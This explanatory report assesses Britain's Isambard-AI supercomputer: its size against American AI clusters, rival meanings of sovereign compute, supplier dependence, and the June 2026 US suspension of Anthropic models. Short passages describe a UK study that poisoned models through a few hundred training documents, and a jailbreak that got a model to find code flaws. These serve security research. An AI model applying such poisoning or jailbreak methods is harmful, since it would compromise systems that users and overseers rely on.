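# Isambard-AI and the sovereign compute debate: scale, NVIDIA dependence and international comparisons

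## What Isambard-AI is, and four views of its worth

Isambard-AI is the most powerful computer in Britain and the largest that the British state has bought for artificial intelligence. Named after the Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, it stands in a car park on a science park outside Bristol and is run by the university's Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for free time on it through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a government programme that also pays for a smaller machine in Cambridge. Ministers count it as "sovereign" computing capacity, meaning roughly capacity that Britain can direct for its own purposes. Some people dispute that label because the machine's most important chips are American and the leading AI companies use machines many times its size.

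### The machine

Isambard-AI was planned in a hurry. *Isambard-AI* (2024), the design paper by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, reports that the largest British systems of this kind had until then held a few hundred older GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) each. A government review in spring 2023 called for at least 3,000 modern ones, and in July the university offered to host that many. Officials first called on 18 August. A few weeks later they asked for the biggest system that the site's 5-megawatt power supply could support. The American companies Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which built the machine, and NVIDIA, which designs the chips, fitted 5,448 GPUs within that limit.

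Each of these is a GH200 superchip, a single part that joins an Arm-based processor to an H100, NVIDIA's Hopper-generation AI chip. Four superchips make a node, and the machine has 1,362 nodes in a room that Olson (2026) compares to half a tennis court in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, a Bloomberg column. The government spent £225 million on the machine, and the designers expected the total to pass £300 million with electricity and staff for five or six years. They hoped to have the whole machine running by the end of 2024. It started in July 2025, later than planned but still quick compared with the three to five years that the University of Bristol gives as normal in *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

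Engineers measure the speed of such machines in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, and an exaflop machine does a billion billion of them a second. The speed depends on the number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but fast and good enough for much AI work, Isambard-AI peaks at about 21 exaflops. In 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations, it peaks at around 0.2 exaflops, about a hundredth as much. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, uses 64-bit arithmetic. Isambard-AI ranked 11th in November 2025 and 15th a year later, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Most private AI clusters are not entered in that ranking, so analysts compare them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. Isambard-AI has one H100 in each superchip, which gives it roughly 5,400 H100-equivalents.

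Training and inference compete for the chips. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers, which takes thousands of tightly connected chips weeks to do. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and an operator can spread it over many separate machines. A country needs enough chips in one place to train its own large models, and enough chips for inference to serve them to many people.

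### Three senses of "sovereign"

A computer is sovereign by location if it sits on British soil, within reach of British courts. It is sovereign by ownership if a public body (or, in some definitions, a domestic company) holds it and decides who uses it. It is sovereign in supply if no foreign company or government could stop it working or block its replacement. Isambard-AI meets the test of location, and it meets the test of ownership because public money bought it and a government committee allocates its time, but it clearly fails the test of supply.

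Governments choose the sense that suits them. Britain's AI action plan, as Chatham House summarises it, divides computing into capacity that the state owns or allocates, private capacity inside the country, and capacity abroad that comes through foreign partners. Canada has chosen ownership. McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, reports that its new fund will cover up to 80 per cent of computing costs if Canadians own and control the supplier. Few people who have looked at the law are satisfied with location alone, because the American CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the United States to require American companies to hand over data they hold anywhere in the world, according to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026). The same briefing finds little agreement on what digital sovereignty is or what it should achieve. Much of the disagreement over Isambard-AI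 comes from people using "sovereign" to mean different things.

### "Good enough"

Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre and led the project, compares Isambard-AI with what the UK had before. In 2023, he says in The Economist's *Meet Isambard AI* (2025), "the UK didn't really have any AI infrastructure". He and his co-authors estimated that the new machine would increase the country's total AI computing power about thirtyfold. Some research groups needed that increase to pursue their projects at all. Dima Damen's team at Bristol had helped to assemble the world's largest collection of video from wearable cameras but had no computer powerful enough to use it. Pontus Stenetorp of University College London runs BritLLM, a project to build open language models that suit British needs. In the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*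 (2025), he credits the machine with letting his group produce multilingual models that match the state of the art.

McIntosh-Smith accepts that Bristol cannot rival the best American models, but he told Olson, "You can still build something that's good enough." Most of what companies want from a language model is routine. A bank that needs summaries of its internal reports does not need a model that can do advanced mathematics, but it does need to be sure that the model will still be available next year. Cosine, a start-up with time on Isambard-AI, is training a model that banks, telephone companies and arms manufacturers could run on their own servers without sending data outside. Its case to customers became stronger in June 2026, when an American government order briefly cut off foreign users from two models made by Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

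Olson herself raises an objection to this argument, which is that Chinese companies already publish models that anyone may download and run. If a good-enough model will do, the bank can already download one for free and run it on its own servers, where nobody can switch it off. The risk of a foreign cut-off therefore favours a British model over a rented American one, but hardly over a downloaded Chinese one. Olson replies that British customers get a say in what a domestic model learns, and that the same public money also pays for medical research. The firms advising Cosine do have that say, but its value will be hard to judge until there is a product. Hazell (2026), who works at the Bristol centre, wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* in June that Cosine aimed to deliver its model in late 2026. By December, Olson was giving the date as early 2027.

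The medical and scientific work is easier to justify, because the case for it depends on neither a frontier model nor a threat from Washington. Researchers at Oxford are using the machine to train AI that helps design personalised cancer vaccines, and a group at Imperial College London is using National Health Service data to build a model that might detect Alzheimer's disease from an early blood test. One can approve of this work without calling it sovereignty, but Olson does, arguing that a country that sets its own research priorities, and has the computer to pursue them, has some say over what AI is for.

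### "A rounding error"

McIntosh-Smith's team wants a bigger machine and has secured access to ten times as much electrical power for a successor in the field opposite. It therefore partly agrees with those who think Isambard-AI is too small.

The Economist made that complaint most memorably, calling the machine a panic buy after its reporter toured the site shortly after the launch. The article compared the £2 billion that the government had pledged for AI with the $320 billion that America's biggest technology firms would spend on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The British sum is less than one per cent of the American one, hence the "rounding error". Isambard-AI was too small to train the largest language models, and five other countries had stronger machines. Britain was not well placed to catch up either. The United Arab Emirates has oil money and sunshine and Canada has cheap energy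 and land, whereas British electricity is among the most expensive in Europe. The article added that if the AI race has a single winner, third place behind America and China will be worth little.

Much depends on that "if". The same article quotes Guy Podjarny, founder of the software start-up Tessl, who thinks the profits may go to firms that build applications on other people's models. In that case, a middling country could do well with modest computing, some good data and clever companies. But the article ends by asking for more machines like Isambard-AI, so it is hardly a case against having built it.

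Two reports that the government commissioned and published in November 2026, both described by Salmon, come closest to estimating how much more compute is needed. The consultants London Economics judged the early phase of AIRR a success and found that capacity had met demand in the period they studied. But they also found that demand was starting to strain that capacity, chiefly because Sovereign AI, the government's £500 million venture fund for AI start-ups, was giving its companies time on the machines. Technopolis, another consultancy, forecast that British demand would rise from between 33 and 40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031.

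The second forecast starts from an estimate that demand today is 33 billion hours a year, which would take nearly four million H100s running day and night, or close to seven hundred Isambard-AIs. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of British demand, yet Isambard-AI running non-stop would supply only 0.1 to 0.15 per cent of those hours. The 15 per cent may be a share of users or projects rather than hours. The estimates also rest partly on a survey that, as Technopolis acknowledges, probably over-represents people who already use the national machines. It is plausible that demand is growing fast, but these numbers are too uncertain to use for sizing a data centre.

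Parliament has shown less interest in adding capacity than one might expect. In an exchange in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said that computing hardware was "no longer an issue in this country". He and several colleagues wanted a British language model to run on it. Ministers have conceded that more hardware is needed. Kanishka Narayan, then a minister in the technology department, said in a written answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Britain would spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030 and expand AIRR twentyfold. He and the scale critics still disagree about whether AIRR, which is starting from a small base, would be large even after that expansion.

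### Sovereignty or managed dependence

A bigger machine would not satisfy a different group of critics, most of them at Cambridge. In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, Turobov (2025) writes that control of a technology matters, not its origin. A government that can use AI only on one supplier's terms has "rented access", and the supplier can change those terms. With control, Britain could audit the algorithms that hospitals and welfare offices use, keep sensitive data under British law, and switch suppliers when prices rise. It would also have more influence over international technical standards, and British start-ups could build on public infrastructure alongside foreign firms. Turobov notes that American export controls, sanctions rules and cloud contracts all reserve a right to cut customers off.

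Isambard-AI does fairly well by this test. British staff run it and a British committee decides who uses it. A cloud company can close an account from its head office, but a machine in Bristol is much harder to shut down, even if its operators still rely on America for parts and the next generation of chips. Turobov's criticism applies mainly to the software and cloud services that Whitehall departments and health trusts buy from single foreign vendors.

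ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) comes closer to home. Its authors, at Cambridge University's AI programme, take sovereignty to mean a country's ability to develop, control and govern AI by its own priorities. They ask whether Britain's £2 billion of commitments, with the American partnerships that accompany them, will buy that or only "managed dependence". Their answer, after a workshop in July 2025 with people from universities, industry, government and campaign groups, is "not yet".

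The paper argues that the state funds the supply of AI, through computers, research grants and money for start-ups, but that public services then buy their AI from established foreign companies. Without a big customer at home, a British firm struggles to grow and eventually sells itself or moves abroad. The paper cites Tract, an AI company that closed after two years and whose founders blamed a British market too small and too resistant to change. On this account, taxpayers can fund a first-rate computer that is used for first-rate work, while overseas businesses collect the benefit. The paper recommends that the government act as first customer for British AI, use competition policy to stop suppliers from locking buyers in, support open-source models, and form partnerships that oblige foreign firms to share what they know. More chips would achieve none of these, though the paper favours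 using public computing for the open-source work.

Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, raised much the same worry with the government on 1 June 2026, saying that Britain helps its AI companies to start and then loses them to foreign investors as they grow (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, the junior minister who replied, pointed to public computing as one reason for firms to stay. She also said that the state's main framework for buying cloud services neither selects nor excludes suppliers purely by nationality, which comes close to rejecting the Cambridge remedy. However, she mentioned work on making the government an early customer for start-ups that the fund backs.

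Others worry about dependence without making an economic argument. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, thinks Britain needs its own AI because foreigners could cut off access to theirs. The House of Lords Library briefing quotes Matthias Bauer, of the European Centre for International Political Economy, who said in 2025 that he was "highly sceptical" that Washington would ever suspend digital services to Europe. The order against Anthropic's models came the following year. It applied to two models and did not last long, so it hardly refutes him, but it makes his scepticism harder to hold with confidence.

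### Leverage

Ministers reply that no country can be fully independent. NVIDIA depends on a Taiwanese company to make its chips, and that company depends on Dutch machines. No country owns every layer of the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. But a middling country can own something the others need, so that cutting that country off would hurt them too. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, told defence specialists in her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026) that Britain should be "a keystone in the global tech architecture". In the Lords, Baroness Lloyd summarised the approach as "capability, access and influence" and said that the Sovereign AI fund did not aim at self-sufficiency.

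Narayan gave the most definite version in evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2026, which the House of Lords Library quotes. He said sovereignty means having enough strategic leverage to secure continuing access to what AI requires. He described a ladder with three rungs. A country first obtains enough critical inputs, above all advanced chips, then buys from several suppliers so that it can bargain, and finally builds its own. *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced the state's investment in Fractile, a chip designer with offices in Bristol and London. That investment and the UK AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 both belong on the top rung.

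Isambard-AI belongs on the bottom one. It is a stock of chips that no foreign government would miss. It may help with leverage indirectly, though, by supporting Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and has expertise that other countries want. Hazell reports that the institute used Isambard-AI for a study with Anthropic and the Turing Institute on data poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training material.

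HPE also holds the leverage view. Matt Harris, who runs its British business, made the case in *HPE at London Tech Week*, written after a technology conference in June 2026. He regrets that Britain let a few American cloud companies become indispensable, and he wants it to decide deliberately which parts of the stack to own, control or influence. He would have Britain work with foreign suppliers on condition that data, operations and decisions stay in British hands. That condition doesn't cover who makes the machine, which benefits HPE as a manufacturer. Harris calls Isambard-AI a blueprint for the £750 million national AI supercomputer that ministers had just announced, and HPE is an obvious candidate to build it. NVIDIA is in a similar position. The Economist named its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the biggest advocate of sovereign AI, and NVIDIA sells the chips that countries need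 if they take his advice.

People with no hardware to sell have reached similar conclusions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that middle powers can't match America or China across the whole stack and shouldn't seek self-sufficiency. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026), a colleague of Turobov's at Cambridge, would rather see such countries pool complementary strengths than pursue an independence they can't reach.

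A government can claim leverage for almost anything. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that ministers had not identified which dependencies are unacceptable, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for an agreed definition of sovereignty and a list of the services where it matters most. Until ministers supply that definition, nobody can check whether a purchase brings Britain closer to sovereignty. In September 2025 Lord Vallance, then science minister, mentioned Isambard-AI among the things that showed "a lot of sovereign capability" taking shape (Hansard, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2025). He was right by the standard of Narayan's ladder, in the sense that Britain now had some chips.

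Evidence can help settle some of these disagreements. McIntosh-Smith and The Economist disagree about whether some five thousand chips are enough to train models that people will actually use, or whether a machine so much smaller than the American clusters is only a fine research facility. The Cambridge critics and the ministers disagree about control, which depends on what an American company or president could do in practice to the computer already in Bristol and to its replacement. The last question is how to design public spending on AI computing. The United States, the European Union and Japan have all funded it on different terms, and one of them may have found a better way.

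## Is it large enough to matter?

Isambard-AI's advertised speed of 21 exaflops is a peak that few people who train models on it will approach. The figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for models in which a programmer has set half the numbers to zero in a regular pattern. The chip skips the zeros, and NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. NVIDIA's data sheet for the GH200 superchip lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with the footnote "With sparsity", which comes to 21.6 exaflops across Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips. Without sparsity, the machine peaks at 10.8 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and 5.4 in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that many developers use for training.

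McIntosh-Smith and colleagues nevertheless gave 21 exaflops as the speed for training language models, where developers rarely use sparsity. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* relies on the same figure when it says that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation a second, would need 80 years to match one second of the machine's work. At the machine's speed of 5.4 exaflops in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, they would need about 21 years. The same reduction applies to every H100, so it doesn't affect comparisons in H100-equivalents, but 5.4 exaflops is the better starting point for estimating how long a job will take.

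The TOP500 rank is misleading for a different reason: it reflects only 64-bit speed, and only among the machines that "happened to submit" a result (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, 2025). Few big AI clusters are among them. Isambard-AI slipped four places in a year because other machines entered above it, including LineShine in Shenzhen, which entered in first place with 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, June 2026). LineShine is about ten times as fast as Isambard-AI at 64-bit arithmetic, which is useful to know for a climate simulation but is little help in judging which machine would train a language model sooner.

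### Beside the largest clusters

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its running log, *AI data centers updates*, put OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 764,000 H100-equivalents on 28 October 2026, or 140 times Isambard-AI. On 1 November the estimate rose to 1,019,000, or 187 times Isambard-AI, an increase equal to about 47 Isambard-AIs.

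| Site | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Capacity relative to Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | under 5 MW | 1 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), October 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 150 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 187 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | about 1.1 million, a projection for July 2026 | 946 MW in November 2026 | about 200 |

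The ranking of AI data centers depends on whether they are compared by power or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first and Abilene third, yet Abilene has more computing capacity because its newer NVIDIA chips provide over 50% more computing per megawatt. News reports often give only the power, which can make an older or less efficient site seem to have more computing capacity than it does.

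Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, an error that would hardly matter when the ratio is above a hundred. A more serious problem is that a company may split one of these sites among many jobs, so comparing the whole site with the whole of Isambard-AI exaggerates the gap for any single training run. But the comparison also leaves out the company's other sites, and Epoch lists Anthropic as a user of at least five. Olson's own comparison was with the roughly 220,000 NVIDIA chips that Anthropic can use at a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. That site last held the record in the first half of 2025, and the record is now about five times higher.

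### What it could train

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of operations it takes. No run achieves a machine's peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A reasonable assumption for a well-managed run is 40 per cent of the peak, a share called the utilisation. At that rate, all of Isambard-AI does about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take it 54 days, and a run of 10²⁶ would take 540 days.

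The second figure is weaker evidence that Bristol cannot compete than most people would have thought until recently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the total covers both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

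The British state owns a machine that could, on paper, perform as many operations as were used to train some of the best models in the world. backslashN presents this sort of arithmetic as alarming, because many proposals for international agreements on AI assume that inspectors need to watch only very large clusters. For Britain the arithmetic is encouraging, though much less than it appears to be.

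The committee that allocates time would have to shut out every other user for eighteen months to make such a run. At present it gives about three quarters of the time to academic research and a quarter to companies. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million chip-hours a year, and Bristol counts close to 4,000 users, which works out to about 1.4 chips running continuously for each user. The slowness of the run would also be a disadvantage. Abilene could do 10²⁶ operations in about three days at the same utilisation, and a model that took until mid-2028 to train would be competing with whatever the American companies had released by then.

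The final training run is also only part of the work. A laboratory first makes many smaller runs to find out which data and methods work, and afterwards it needs chips to serve the finished model to customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how computing is divided among such purposes as one of three things the public should be able to track. The Bristol centre is only now preparing an inference service, helped by research from Doubleword, a company backed by the state's Sovereign AI fund. Its staff of about 35 run a supercomputer for other people, which is a different job from developing a frontier model.

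Anthropic's totals are low mainly because of what its researchers know. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he still thinks computing may be the most important resource for AI research. The companies keep most of their methods secret, so Britain could buy the chips and still lack those algorithms, in which case it would need more operations, perhaps many more, to reach the same result.

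Isambard-AI is better suited to training McIntosh-Smith's "good enough" model. Two months on the whole machine, or eight months on a quarter of it, would provide 10²⁵ operations, which is plenty to train a model for routine office work. The Economist was right that Isambard-AI is too small to compete at the top, but a country can do a good deal without competing at that level.

### What people do with it

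Cosine's model will be the best test of that claim. *AI firm uses Bristol supercomputer to train UK-controlled model for sensitive sectors* (Covill, 2026) describes it as a "frontier" language model called Lumen Sovereign and names BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems, PwC and Thales among the partners. The "frontier" label is questionable, because if Cosine had all the time that Isambard-AI gives to companies for six months, it could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of 10²⁶. Cosine could get further by starting from an open model that someone else had trained, but the result would then owe less to British computing. The partners matter more than the label, because a bank that has helped to specify a model is more likely to use it.

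Most of the other projects do not need a frontier cluster. UK-LLM, Pontus Stenetorp's project, builds models for Welsh, Scots Gaelic and Cornish, which large international models often neglect, and for specialised material such as English case law. His team was queuing for the machine before it officially opened, but more chips would help only up to a point because there is little written Cornish to train on. Nightingale AI, led by Imperial College London, combines National Health Service data at a scale few have tried before. A Bristol group has trained AI to spot illness in dairy cows from cameras around a farm. The University of Bristol does not give the size of any of these models in its account of the first year.

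The strongest case for a modest machine may be the AI Security Institute's data-poisoning study, which found that an attacker could compromise a model by corrupting a few hundred of its training documents. That was far fewer than the researchers had expected. Most people would guess some percentage of the total, which for a large model would be an enormous number of documents. Companies that train models on text from the open internet need to know this, and finding it out requires training models on corrupted data, not just sending questions to a finished commercial model. The institute has also used the machine to study whether the way AI is portrayed in a model's training text affects how the model later behaves. Both projects gave a British public body knowledge about advanced AI that it could not have gained by renting access to an American supplier's models.

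### Demand, and what it proves

Demand for the machine is clearly high. Olson reports that it runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, with a little slack to keep queues short, and that some applicants have asked for ten times as much time as there is. Bristol says every call for applications has drawn more requests than it could meet. The 90 per cent figure is occupancy, the share of the machine that people have booked, and a fully booked machine may still achieve well under half its peak speed.

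London Economics found that capacity had met demand in the period it studied. The two accounts can both be right if the consultants were looking mainly at the early months, before the start-ups from the Sovereign AI fund arrived. But time on Isambard-AI is free, and a free service can be oversubscribed at almost any size. McIntosh-Smith's reason for not charging is that some socially valuable projects would lose out. He is probably right, but it means there is no price to show how much each project's team values its time on the machine.

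Surveys measure the benefit more directly. In May 2026, 87 per cent of users said their work would have been impossible without free access. According to Salmon, London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities, and about two fifths of the users it surveyed said access had led to new innovations, products or services. These are good numbers for a new facility, but the users surveyed had received something valuable for free and may want more of it. A survey of users also can't show what the rejected applicants would have done.

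A companion report estimates that Britain's investments in AI computing return £6 for every £1 of public money. That estimate covers more than Isambard-AI, and much of it is probably a forecast, since the machine has been fully running for little more than a year. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) estimated a return of £8.30 per £1 for the Edinburgh machine that British scientists had used for simulations since 2021. The methods may differ, so the two figures don't establish that simulation returns more than AI, but the £6 estimate is not evidence that AI computing is an exceptional investment. Both figures are also averages across a whole programme. They don't show what each additional chip would return, so they can't help a minister choose between five thousand chips and fifty thousand.

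### Twentyfold by 2030

The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) nevertheless promises to raise AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI ExaFLOPS" by 2030, for over £1 billion. The starting figure is Isambard-AI's 8-bit peak with sparsity, and by the same measure 420 exaflops is about 106,000 H100-equivalents. The Colossus 1 data centre had 100,000 in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the plan succeeds, Britain's public AI machines will together have about as much computing capacity in 2030 as that one American site had in 2024.

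The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it grows twentyfold in about 30 months. AIRR has roughly five years to grow twentyfold, and in that time the record would grow about 380-fold. The trend may well slow. On 30 October Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. Power is also growing more slowly than computing. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, only a little over twice what New Carlisle has today. But growth would have to slow to one doubling every 14 months for AIRR to remain the same fraction of the record.

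The budget looks tight as well. Epoch puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, or about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, AIRR's extra capacity would cost around $3 billion, more than twice the £1 billion in the roadmap. Chips should become cheaper by 2030, and the government hopes to bring in private partners and rent some of the capacity from cloud companies. It could also reach the target by counting generously, because the roadmap's explanation of "AI ExaFLOPs" doesn't specify a number format, and newer chips have a 4-bit mode with a higher peak still. A figure in H100-equivalents would make the pledge easier to check in 2030.

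Progress has been slow. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that neither of the AIRR machines had gained any capacity since the launch. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, in place of Dawn, which he was describing. The general-purpose national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will handle both simulations and AI, was due to start work in 2027 under the roadmap. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run it, now expects to name a supplier in early 2027 and open the service in the first quarter of 2028. Builders finished the frame in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). But the state's research funding agency has already closed ARCHER2, leaving a gap of more than a year. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, finds the decision to close it inexplicable.

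Electricity may be a harder limit than money. The Edinburgh computer will have 24 MW. The Bristol team has secured about 50 MW for a successor, ten times its present supply. With chips as efficient as Abilene's, that would support some 62,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the 2030 target on one site. This supply is valuable because new grid connections are hard to get in the UK. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that a start-up's planned 50 MW data centre, which could grow to 90 MW, may not get enough power this decade. Even 90 MW is about a ninth of what Abilene has now.

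The Tony Blair Institute concludes that Britain should not try to compete in training frontier models. It puts the country's entire computing capacity at about 1.8 gigawatts, much of it unsuited to AI, and New Carlisle alone now has more than half that much power. The institute would rather Britain concentrated on using AI widely in hospitals, schools, government and industry. Given the evidence about scale, this is sensible advice, but running the models still takes chips. The UK government estimates in an evidence annex that public-sector demand for computing could reach 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, mostly because of AI in healthcare and complex modelling. At Abilene's efficiency, that would power nearly 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what the twentyfold expansion would provide.

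## How far Britain depends on NVIDIA, HPE and the United States

Britain will probably buy most of the extra chips it wants from American companies, as it did the first 5,448. That gives those companies, and the government that regulates them, a great deal of power over whatever replaces the machine now running in Bristol, but fairly little over that machine itself.

### Who controls each layer

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues record who supplied the equipment in Isambard-AI, but not the terms on which HPE and NVIDIA provide spare parts and support. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferences from how such machines generally work.

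| Layer | Who controls it | What a supplier or Washington could withhold | When it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA (US), using processor designs from Arm (UK, Japanese-owned) | New chips | At the next purchase |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), using machines from ASML (Netherlands) | New and replacement chips | At the next purchase, or when spares run out |
| Chip software | NVIDIA, through CUDA and its drivers | Updates and security fixes | Over months, as new AI software drops old versions |
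| Cabinets, cooling and network | HPE (US), with its Cray EX system and Slingshot network | Spare parts, updates, engineers' help | Over months, with each failure |
| Storage | HPE and VAST Data (both US) | Spare parts, engineers' help | At the first serious fault |
| Management software | HPE and open-source projects, with additions from Bristol | HPE's future improvements | Slowly, because Bristol can maintain its own copy |
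| Operation | University of Bristol staff | Nothing directly | Not applicable |

None of these suppliers could stop the machine overnight just by refusing to deal with Britain, and there is no good public evidence that NVIDIA can switch off a GH200 remotely.

Without spare parts, the machine would lose capacity gradually, because engineers can remove a blade, the tray that holds the chips, while the rest of the system keeps running. If 5 per cent of the superchips failed each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 4,900 would still work after two years. Storage is more worrying because the main store is a shared HPE system with 1,056 flash drives, and a fault that nobody in Bristol could repair might halt most of the work at once.

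HPE would be hard to replace. Each of its cabinets holds 440 superchips, whereas NVIDIA's own rack for the same part held 32, and the car park had no room for anything less dense. HPE achieves that density by designing the blades, cooling and network as one product, so Bristol could not fill a gap with another company's servers. The Slingshot network that connects the chips descends partly from the work of Gnodal, a Bristol company that the American supercomputer maker Cray bought in 2013, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. HPE later bought Cray.

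A refusal to sell new chips would do the most damage. The designers expected Isambard-AI to last five or six years, so it will need replacing around 2030, and the government still has to buy nearly all the capacity it has promised by then. An embargo would leave the present machine working but stop the expansion immediately.

NVIDIA also depends on a British company, because it needs designs from Arm, which has its headquarters in Cambridge, for the processor half of the superchip. This is the kind of leverage ministers want, but it would be awkward to use. SoftBank of Japan owns most of Arm, and restricting Arm's exports would hurt one of Britain's few technology giants.

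### The June 2026 suspension

The United States showed in June 2026 how abruptly it can cut off foreigners' access to technology, although it restricted AI models, not chips. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, which it had launched only days before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed on.

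The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard were applied generally. Anthropic had also been quarrelling with the Trump administration for months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge found that this was apparently meant as punishment.

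Britain was not involved in that dispute but still lost access. Sir Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House. A source close to President Trump saw "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Next Web. Narayan, the AI minister, said that the most advanced AI in the world had been "cut off for everyone in Britain", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. He took the loss of access as evidence that the country needed sovereign capability.

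In the Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a danger to national security. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Baroness Lloyd did not answer directly, but said Britain would build "technologies that no one else can do without". Britain already had something similar in its AI Security Institute, which Anthropic names among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Any leverage that expertise gave Britain was not enough to win an exemption.

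Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). For a few days, they had a leading model that their British counterparts could not use. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, 19 days after the order (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

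Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its future frontier models for weaknesses before release. Bove thinks the risk of another shut-off remains. Moving to a different American company would not necessarily remove that risk, because Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

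### What the order means for Bristol

Hazell, writing while the models were still off, argued that the episode alone made the case for sovereign AI, because anyone who rents AI from abroad can have it switched off by someone else. He is right about renting. A letter to a company in San Francisco would not stop a model that a British organisation runs from its own copy in Bristol.

Isambard-AI would not have kept Fable 5 available in Britain, because Anthropic does not give out copies of the model. In June, the practical alternatives for British users who lost access were Anthropic's older models, a rival company's models, or models that were free to download. Cosine's British model was still in training. Had it been ready, it would have been safe from a foreign order, but the suspension does not show whether it could have done Fable 5's work.

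Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that Washington had in effect used the "kill switch" that some Europeans feared. The term fits a rented model much better than an installed chip. The order did not apply to hardware, so it is not evidence that anyone in America can turn off Isambard-AI.

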